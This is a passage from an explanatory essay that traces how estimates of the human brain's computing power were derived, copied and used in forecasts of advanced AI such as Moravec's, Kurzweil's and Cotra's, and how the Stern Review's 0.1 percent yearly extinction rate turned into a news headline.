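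Kurzweil was using 200 per second well before his 1999 book. His *Library Journal* column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) already gives 100 trillion connections, "about 200 computations per second" and a total of 2 × 10¹⁶, with no source for the rate. The 2005 book ties its total to a reset time of five milliseconds. A neuron that needs five milliseconds to recover after firing can fire at most 200 times a second, so Kurzweil appears to have used a maximum where the formula needs an average.

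One possible defence is that manufacturers rate computers by their peak speed, so a brain's peak may be the fair comparison. But a chip can run near its peak for long periods, and the brain doesn't have the energy to fire all its neurons 200 times a second. Another possible defence is that 200 could be the number of times a second a simulation has to update each synapse, whether or not an impulse arrives. The arithmetic would then be fine, but the result would describe one way of programming a computer, not how often anything happens in a brain.

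High rates are also common in popular writing. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* found informal sources that gave figures from below 1 to 200 per second without references. One of them, NeuWrite West's *Ask a Neuroscientist!*, multiplies that range by 100 trillion synapses, though its writer admits being unsure where the 100 trillion came from. The top of the range gives 2 × 10¹⁶, the same as Kurzweil's total. A reader who saw both could easily take one as confirmation of the other.

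### How often neurons fire

Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* puts the highest firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 impulses per second. Carlsmith reports far lower averages, usually between 0.01 and 10 impulses per second in recordings from living brains.

Even these recordings probably overstate the average, because electrodes are more likely to pick up neurons that fire often. Some studies suggest that at least 90 percent of neurons are so quiet that researchers would normally miss them. If those neurons almost never fire, the true average is about a tenth of the recorded one. AI Impacts applies this correction to recordings from the visual areas of cats and macaques, which lowers the average from 3 to 18 impulses per second to 0.3 to 1.8.

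A different approach estimates how many impulses the brain's energy supply can support. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) describes a calculation that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003 for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The calculation measures energy in molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel.

1. Brain scans show how quickly the cortex consumes glucose, which implies that it uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
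2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes. Energy use falls by roughly 50 percent when researchers disable the pumps with a drug.
3. The pumps need 1.3 × 10²¹ just to keep cells in their resting state, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for impulses.
4. One impulse costs about 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules, so the cortex can afford 2.7 billion impulses per second.
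5. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so each can fire about 0.14 times per second.

Lennie's published answer is 0.16, because the final division uses 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules per impulse instead of 2.4 × 10⁹. AI Impacts noticed the inconsistency and considered it minor.

The third step is more sensitive to error because it subtracts one large number from another of similar size. If resting energy use were 10 percent lower, the energy left for impulses would be a third higher. The energy used per impulse is also uncertain, since Lennie scaled it up from estimates for rats. Other researchers think that mammals use a much larger share of the brain's energy for signalling. But even if impulses used all of the cortex's energy, the rate would rise only about eightfold, to roughly 1.3 per second. By Lennie's figures, as Carlsmith reports them, an average of 1.8 per second would take more energy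 than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body does.

To extend this to the whole brain, AI Impacts assumed that firing rates scale with energy use per unit of volume. The neocortex has about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 percent of its energy, so the average for the whole brain would be 0.16 × 0.8 / 0.44, or 0.29 per second. AI Impacts says it is not very confident in the method and gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 per second. Carlsmith thought this reasonable and used 0.1 to 1. He notes that the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10, so Merkle's rate is high but within the range some neuroscientists accept.

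The formula requires the rate at which synapses carry impulses, but these rates are for the firing of neurons. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* explains that the synaptic rate has been too hard to determine, so the neuron firing rate is used instead. An average over neurons gives a cell with ten outgoing synapses the same weight as one with ten thousand. The formula therefore underestimates synaptic operations if well-connected neurons fire more often than the rest, and overestimates them if they fire less often.

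### A synapse count that moved from the cortex to the brain

The number of synapses has also been misreported. In a 2005 article, the neurologist David Drachman wrote that the neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, which makes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* checked how Wikipedia used these figures in April 2015. Wikipedia cited Drachman but applied the 7,000 average to all of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which implies 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, five times as many. The same passage gave an inconsistent adult total of 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴.

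Most of the brain's neurons are very different from those in the neocortex. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Most of these are small granule cells with only a handful of synapses each.

AI Impacts made its own estimate of the number of synapses in the brain by scaling up from the neocortex. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are distributed in proportion to volume, and 2.3 times as many if they are distributed in proportion to energy use. That gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the range that the previous section used for memory. This is also an extrapolation, because AI Impacts had found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the neocortex, but anyone can follow the calculation and replace its inputs.

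*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) repeats the mistake. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses and 4.7 bits to get a memory capacity of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and argues that this is about 3.4 times too small for what a brain has to store. The error weakens the paper's own case, because with 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses the capacity would be 6 to 11 times too small. The paper also credits Landauer with an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits from tests of human memory, which is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times his actual estimate.

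### Merkle's estimate with newer inputs

With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 impulses per second, the formula gives

1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ 

to

3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴

synaptic operations per second. Merkle's 10¹⁶ is between 16 and 560 times higher. His synapse count accounts for a factor of three to six, and his firing rate for a factor of five to a hundred.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives the same range in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the connections in a network. *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts this range to 0.9 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in a small number of computers. Counting one FLOP per impulse instead would give a figure about 500 times lower. The choice of conversion therefore changes the estimate as much as the full range of disputed firing rates does.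 AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains.

A lower count also reduces the brain's estimated efficiency advantage over computers. Mead divided the brain's power consumption by 10¹⁶ operations and found the brain ten million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine. With 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, the brain would be 20,000 to 600,000 times more efficient. Stanford University's *Our Technology* credits him with correctly predicting that a modern computer would need ten million times as much energy to carry out one instruction as a brain needs to activate one synapse. Whether he was right depends on a count that nobody has measured, and on treating a computer instruction and a synapse activation as comparable.

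Merkle did not rely on the formula alone. He checked it in two other ways, using energy and the retina.

The energy check estimates how far nerve impulses can travel on the brain's power supply. In nerve fibres with a fatty insulating sheath, an impulse jumps between gaps in the sheath about a millimetre apart. Merkle calculated from the membrane's electrical properties that each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He assumed that 10 watts were available for computation, which allows at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

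To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks did not normally give. He reasoned that people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and that in this time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so each jump counts as about one synaptic operation. But this counts only the synapses a signal crosses in sequence. Nerve fibres branch, and a single impulse can reach thousands of synapses, so it could reach many more than one per millimetre.

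Merkle described the energy-based estimate as only slightly smaller than the 10¹⁶ from the formula, though it is a fifth as large. He had also called it an upper bound that was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If it is an upper bound on synaptic operations, 10¹⁶ is too high.

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is better understood than most of the brain. Its output cells compare the brightness of a spot with that of its surroundings. Merkle assumed that each comparison takes about 100 additions and happens about 100 times a second. His reference for this is a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher, so a reader can't look it up. With a million output fibres, the retina would perform 10¹⁰ additions per second. Merkle then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, the ratio of nerve cells in the brain to those in the retina, and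 got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

He noted that this agreed well with an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the same approach. In a later book, Moravec used the brain's memory to support his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). A typical computer had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and 100 trillion synapses at one byte each gave the brain the same ratio. But the byte was an assumption, introduced with "lets say", and if he had chosen one bit, the ratio would have been off by a factor of eight.

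The retina method's result also depends heavily on how much of the retina's behaviour a computer has to copy. Carlsmith scaled up several estimates, including some from recent neural networks that predict when the retina's cells fire, and got 10¹² to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Merkle settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Only the upper end resembles the other estimates in the table, and of his three methods, only the formula produced a number that high.

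### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Merkle's and Kurzweil's totals differ by only a factor of two, even though Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses and Kurzweil assumes a firing rate twenty times as high. The totals are close by coincidence, and at least one estimate must contain large errors that offset each other.

Carlsmith objects more generally that estimates of this type differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, and share nearly all their assumptions about method. Their helpfulness is therefore "strongly correlated", and if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide, however closely they agree.

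This can happen without any copying. In the mailing list post *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, Steve Witham (1997) recalled predicting in the late 1970s when computers would be able to simulate a brain. Another member replied that he had done the same calculation and got the same result, and wondered how many others had too. Witham's reworked calculation used 10¹³ synapses and 100 calculations per second at each, for a total of 10¹⁵ per second. The formula may not have a single inventor, since anyone with a rough idea of the two inputs could come up with it in a few minutes.

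Estimates that don't use the formula are better evidence, though they have problems too. AI Impacts summarises one by the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives less weight to such comparisons, because nobody knows exactly what the relevant parts of the brain are doing. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because physics limits how much computation the brain's energy supply could support.

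His own range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, at one FLOP per impulse, then allows up to 100 times more for learning and other complications. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

These numbers are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create, and all the memory and communication speed the computer needs. They are not estimates of the minimum needed or of what is "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith explains the difference by comparing the brain to an old steel bridge. An engineer might learn from it how many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel one is equivalent to. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist, that he didn't choose his experts as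 a representative sample, and that the field has no consensus.

He gives probabilities only for the narrower question of how much computing power it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15 percent |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30 percent |
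| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30 percent |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20 percent |
| Above 10²¹ | 5 percent |

Even on that question, he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the answer lies outside 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

### Whether an order of magnitude is close enough

People usually defend these estimates by saying they don't need to be exact. Bostrom acknowledged that people could nit-pick his figure, but calculated that raising it tenfold would delay the arrival of brain-level hardware by only three to five years, because computers were doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months. He also presented 10¹⁷ as an upper bound, where an inflated firing rate does little harm, and gave Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound. He wrote that the true value could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ but "might be much lower".

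The defence holds for a tenfold error. But Kurzweil's firing rate is 100 to 2,000 times the AI Impacts estimate, and a thousandfold error would shift the date by 10 to 15 years at the pace Bostrom assumed. Errors also matter more when no growth in computing power offsets them, such as when comparing a brain's efficiency with a chip's.

Recent publications have better data, but their estimates haven't converged. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain and 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex. In its human recordings, many of them from patients, neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times per second. Multiplying its whole-brain synapse range by those rates gives 5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, all below Merkle's 10¹⁶.

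*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes that each of 86 billion neurons needs 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per firing and fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That rate is the inverse of the refractory period, the brief time after an impulse when a neuron cannot fire again. The paper labels this rate a maximum but presents the total as the computational power of the human brain. This repeats Kurzweil's substitution with a rate five to ten times higher.

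Others take a figure from earlier reviews. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its benchmark of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from Carlsmith. It keeps his condition that the computer should work in a brain-like way, but it describes 10¹⁵ as the estimate he "settled on", which sounds too firm. The figure was his median, and he gave a 25 percent chance that the answer is more than 100 times higher.

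*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the human brain from a literature that it says spans 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says that how much a brain computes has "no canonical answer". It uses the figure as a unit for large amounts of computing power, "a deliberately rough yardstick", and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind. But it misreports a finding by Bartol and colleagues, giving each synapse roughly 4.7 distinguishable states when they had found 26 states, or 4.7 bits.

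## Brain figures as inputs to forecasts of advanced AI

People who ask how fast a brain computes usually want to know when computers will match it. To predict the year, they plot how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys each year, extend the line into the future, and see when it crosses the brain's figure. This forecast relies on a rough estimate of the brain's speed as a premise.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's crossing dates

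The roboticist Hans Moravec used brain figures to forecast advanced AI at least four times, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his forecasts changed.

| When | Brain, operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
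| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec gave up the two early dates because nobody was going to pay for the machines. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and lowered the assumed price of the computer tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing power. His forecast date hardly moved, because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before.

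*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) checks the last figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the figure. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. If his brain figure had been ten times higher, he would have needed an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which is about as plausible.

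Other people soon used the figure as a premise in their own work. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, combined Moravec's 10¹⁴ with then-current hardware prices to see what they implied about human-level hardware, and left a closer examination of the brain estimates for later.

Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, used 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), cuts the brain figure to 10¹⁶ but keeps both dates. His formula for *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, shows why:

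log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It reaches 10¹⁶ in late 2022 and 2 × 10¹⁶ in late 2023. The appendix also mentions but sets aside 10¹⁹, for a simulation that includes more of each neuron's behaviour, which would have given a date of 2031. With newer inputs, the formula for synaptic operations yields 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴, which would have given dates from 2014 to 2019. Brain figures that differ by a factor of 500,000 therefore produce dates only 17 years apart.

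Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain figure would shift his prediction by relatively few years. That is true only because his forecast assumes such steep growth, with computing power doubling every 11 months by 2023. His prices for computation from 2000 onwards also assume, less visibly, that people would buy special hardware for neural networks, at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. By his own conversion, this makes the predicted date about six years earlier.

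The brain figure also contributes to Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, for the "singularity", when he expected machine intelligence to transform human life. The figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is his estimate of the computing power needed to simulate what all the brain's regions do, without copying each neuron in detail. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, ten billion brains give a total of 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity, and $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s.

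Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient and expected researchers to get the software by copying the brain's design. Moravec argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, so he treated a date for hardware as a date for AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Both men's dates are for a computer that can run a brain-like program, but someone also has to produce the program. Moravec expected factories to train robots' software on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but he did not account for those machines in his dates.

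Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her forecast on training. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

Using Carlsmith's work for the same organisation, she first took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate of the brain's computation. She then multiplied by ten to allow for the crudeness of neural networks in 2020, which gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to do what a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words of text.

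Next, Cotra estimated the model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOPs every time the network runs, and she expected 0.1 to 10 runs per second. She settled on about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, which gave 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. One of her three reasons for expecting 0.1 to 10 runs also comes from brain data, which suggest that each synapse receives 0.1 to 2 impulses per second. She credits that range to Carlsmith, but he used 0.1 to 1, and 0.1 to 2 is AI Impacts' best guess. The difference doesn't affect her result.

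The computation needed for training is then

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the number of subjective seconds of experience in one training example, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of examples grows with the size of the network, and α is about 0.8. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. Her median for the training computation runs from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on *H*. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

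She also considered other ways to set the total, and gave each hypothesis a weight.

| Hypothesis | Basis for the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 5 percent |
| Short horizon | The formula, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20 percent |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10 percent |
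| Medium horizon | The formula, with examples lasting hours or days | 30 percent |
| Long horizon | The formula, with examples lasting months or years | 15 percent |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10 percent |
| None of these | More than any hypothesis predicts | 10 percent |

Cotra used the brain figure in every hypothesis except evolution and "none of these". For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, and multiplied 10²¹ such animals by 10,000 FLOP/s each and by 10¹⁶ seconds.

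Finally, she projected the price of computation, how much developers would spend, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a 10 percent chance that training would be affordable by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052.

Cotra kept Carlsmith's wide uncertainty by using a probability distribution that covers several orders of magnitude. She also heeded his warning that hardware is useless without software, since most of her model concerns the cost of producing the software. But Carlsmith estimated how much computation would probably be enough, which he said was not the minimum, and Cotra's model uses his figure to help set the middle of the range for how much is needed. Her formula also counts only FLOPs, so it omits his condition that the computer must have enough memory and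 communication speed.

Ajeya Cotra marked her biological anchors report as a work in progress and asked people not to share it in forms such as key graphics posted on Twitter. With its appendices, the report runs to over 200 pages, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, one of several summaries. Another summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, is by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative. Some retellings introduced small errors. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives 15 percent for short horizons and 20 percent for long ones, apparently the reverse of her figures. Later accounts give her median year as 2050, 2052 or 2053.

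### How far an error in the brain figure moves the date

If computing power grows steadily, the effect of an error is easy to calculate:

change in date = doubling time × log₂(size of error)

A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings. It moves the crossing date by about 10 years if computation doubles every 18 months, and by about 3.3 years if it doubles every six months.

In Cotra's model the same error has a larger effect, because the brain figure determines both *F* and *P*. If the brain figure is ten times too low, the AI being trained needs ten times as much computation for each second of experience. It also has ten times as many parameters, which take 10^0.8, or about six, times as many examples to train. Total training computation rises by a factor of 63, which Cotra rounds to 100. A hundredfold error therefore changes training computation about 4,000-fold, and moves the date by 18 years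 with an 18-month doubling time or six years with a six-month one. This applies to the three horizon hypotheses, which have 65 percent of the weight. Under the lifetime and genome hypotheses, training computation changes only in proportion to the error.

A hundredfold error is a realistic possibility, since Carlsmith gave one at least that large a 40 percent chance even for a neuron-by-neuron model.

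### The rumour that GPT-4 would match the brain

Cotra's 300 trillion parameters were for a hypothetical machine, but in 2021 people began to repeat a similar number for a real one, GPT-4. That August, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Cerebras, told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was still several years away. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so GPT-4 would have had about 570 times as many.

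Bloggers soon put the number in headlines as a fact about GPT-4, without Feldman's name or the word "about". Many people added that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, which suggested that GPT-4 would be as big as a brain. A popular picture on social media showed GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the picture "complete bullshit" in an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March without stating its size.

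The number comes from one man's account of a private conversation, and his company stood to gain if AI developers wanted enormous models. The match with the brain also depends on which synapse count you choose. Using AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses, a model of the rumoured size would have had about a third to a little over half as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Even an exact match would be weak evidence of the model's ability. In Cotra's forecasting model, two networks of the same size can differ by many orders of magnitude in the training they need, depending on the task.

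### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that forecasts of this kind never work, however carefully people estimate the biological figures. In his view, the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the available computing power.

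Yudkowsky's main reason was that a machine will use resources differently from a brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody takes that as a guide to the power consumption of the first human-level AI. He also thought that a calculation based on the most efficient method known today will tend to be too high, because researchers keep finding more efficient ones. And he was suspicious that Cotra's median was about 30 years away, because people have long joked that AI is always forecast to be 30 years away.

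Moravec's 1988 book has been treated as a failed forecast of AI around 2010. This makes the forecast look worse than it was, because it ignores the price of the hardware. Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by then, and he was nearly right. By his own account, he expected affordable machines in 2020 or 2030.

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of Cotra's report. Cold Takes describes the method as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. By the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. A cheaper method would make the date earlier without making the bound wrong. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive for its time, so he didn't mind the comparison.

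The reply answers much of the objection about methods that need less compute, but it works only if brute force would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not far above GPT-3. The reply also fits poorly with how people used the report, since anyone who quotes "2052" is quoting a median rather than a bound. Cotra herself recommended reading her probabilities as a rough central estimate, because some of her simplifications made the date too early and others made it too late.

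Yudkowsky's best argument was about a different input, Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a task every two to three years. He pointed out that, on this assumption, someone using only the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the system that beat a world champion in 2016. He found that absurd because the techniques behind modern neural networks barely existed in 2006.

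### Which inputs proved wrong

The 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts from Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's model had updated Cotra's to include AI that speeds up AI research.

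Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, and ignored the growing length of training runs. They expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. That error in algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

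Cotra's 30 percent had a documented source. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. But the study's rate was already too low for her purpose because it came from an old, fairly easy task, so her adjustment made the error worse. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, which means Epoch's 200 percent also depends on what Epoch chose to measure.

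Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. A blogger called Nostalgebraist quoted this and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Her admission let readers see which number most needed work, but the model didn't reflect her doubt. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, said it was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

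Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the medium-horizon hypothesis. But this tests only the choice of horizon. Hypotheses with 80 percent of the weight use the brain figure, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction. The brain figure is still untested, because nobody can yet compare the estimate with the computation that transformative AI actually took. But faster growth has made such an error less important. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error moves the date for Cotra's horizon hypotheses by about three and a half years.

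The retrospective also rules out the short-horizon hypothesis, on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the time a task takes a person with what Cotra meant by "horizon", which is the length of a training example. She thought that skills learned from short examples might carry over to much longer tasks.

Models descended from Cotra's, including Davidson's, still use brain figures. Other forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people, and forecasters extend the trend. This method requires no estimate of the brain's speed, but it does require a threshold task length. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously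 speed up its own development. The blog Astral Codex Ten warns that this range might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

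## The 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction

Carlsmith and Cotra offered their figures as estimates, and people who misread them mostly misjudged how firm they were. The 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction, by contrast, began in 2006 as a value that economists chose to run a model of climate damage. Ten years later, journalists were using it to tell readers that they were more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

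### What the Stern Review did with the number

The British government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to lead a study of climate change, and he published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change in October 2006. His team had to weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against damage that would fall largely on people who were not yet born. That meant deciding how much those people's welfare should count. The team added up welfare over time with a standard formula:

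*W* = ∫ *u*(*c*(*t*)) e^(−δ*t*) d*t*

Here *c*(*t*) is consumption at time *t*, and *u* is the welfare that people get from it. The factor e^(−δ*t*) reduces the weight of that welfare at a constant rate of δ per year.

Stern's team saw no ethical reason to give people less weight just because they are born later, but accepted that later generations might never exist. If humanity has the same chance δ of being wiped out every year, the chance that it survives *t* years is e^(−δ*t*), which is the factor in the formula. The team set δ at 0.1 percent a year, so welfare a century from now counts about 90 percent as much as welfare today. This rate covers only catastrophes unrelated to climate change, such as a meteorite strike, because the model counts climate damage separately.

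An annex to the Review's second chapter introduces the number in a passage about which values of δ are reasonable. The team did not base it on any data about extinctions. They calculated that 0.1 percent a year makes extinction within a century almost 10 percent likely, and remarked that even this seemed high, since at that rate it would be remarkable for the human race to have lasted so long. This was an understatement, because if the rate had applied for the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance of surviving until now would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷. The team used 0.1 percent anyway, and used the same calculation to argue against economists who preferred larger values, since 1.5 percent a year would give humanity a 78 percent chance of dying out within a century.

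Stern was arguing for cutting emissions, so it was safer for him to choose a number that was too high. A larger δ gives future damage less weight, which weakens the case for cuts. Most of his critics in economics thought 0.1 percent was too low. William Nordhaus, for example, used 1.5 percent in his own climate model. For someone arguing that extinction is a serious danger, it is safer to choose a number that is too low, because an overestimate makes the danger look worse.

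### From "suggested" to a headline

The figure's meaning changed in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, two groups in Oxford. The report, published by the Global Challenges Foundation, covers events that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population, including nuclear war, pandemics and, more speculatively, artificial intelligence.

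In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email to a journalist that he later put online, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman described how a report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues presented the figure. They wrote in the main text that the Stern Review "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". Sandman considers "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, because the suggestion was purely hypothetical. A full-page quotation in the report repeated the sentence and added that, if "this estimate" was correct, extinction was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. Elsewhere in the report, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made clear that nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction robustly.

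On April 29, 2016, *The Atlantic* published an article about the report by Robinson Meyer, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). Its subtitle quoted the comparison with car crashes but began the quotation after the words "If this estimate is correct". A blog post, *the most important report ever human* (2016), preserves some of the original text. Meyer wrote that the Stern Review "estimated" a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates" a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a hundred years. A reader could easily think that two organisations had studied the question, although the second number is just the first one compounded:

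1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Meyer put the risk of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395 per year, or about 0.01 percent, and 1 in 120 over a lifetime, or 0.83 percent. The 9.5 percent risk of extinction is more than 11 times that lifetime risk, but it covers a century, while a lifetime is about 78 years. Over 78 years, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent compounds to 7.5 percent, which is nine times the risk of dying in a car crash.

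Neither result explains why the report said "more than five times". The report may have meant "a typical person" to be someone anywhere in the world. The World Health Organization at the time put road deaths at about 17 a year per 100,000 people, or 0.017 percent, and 0.1 percent is nearly six times that. Meyer applied the comparison to "the average American", whose risk of dying on the road was lower.

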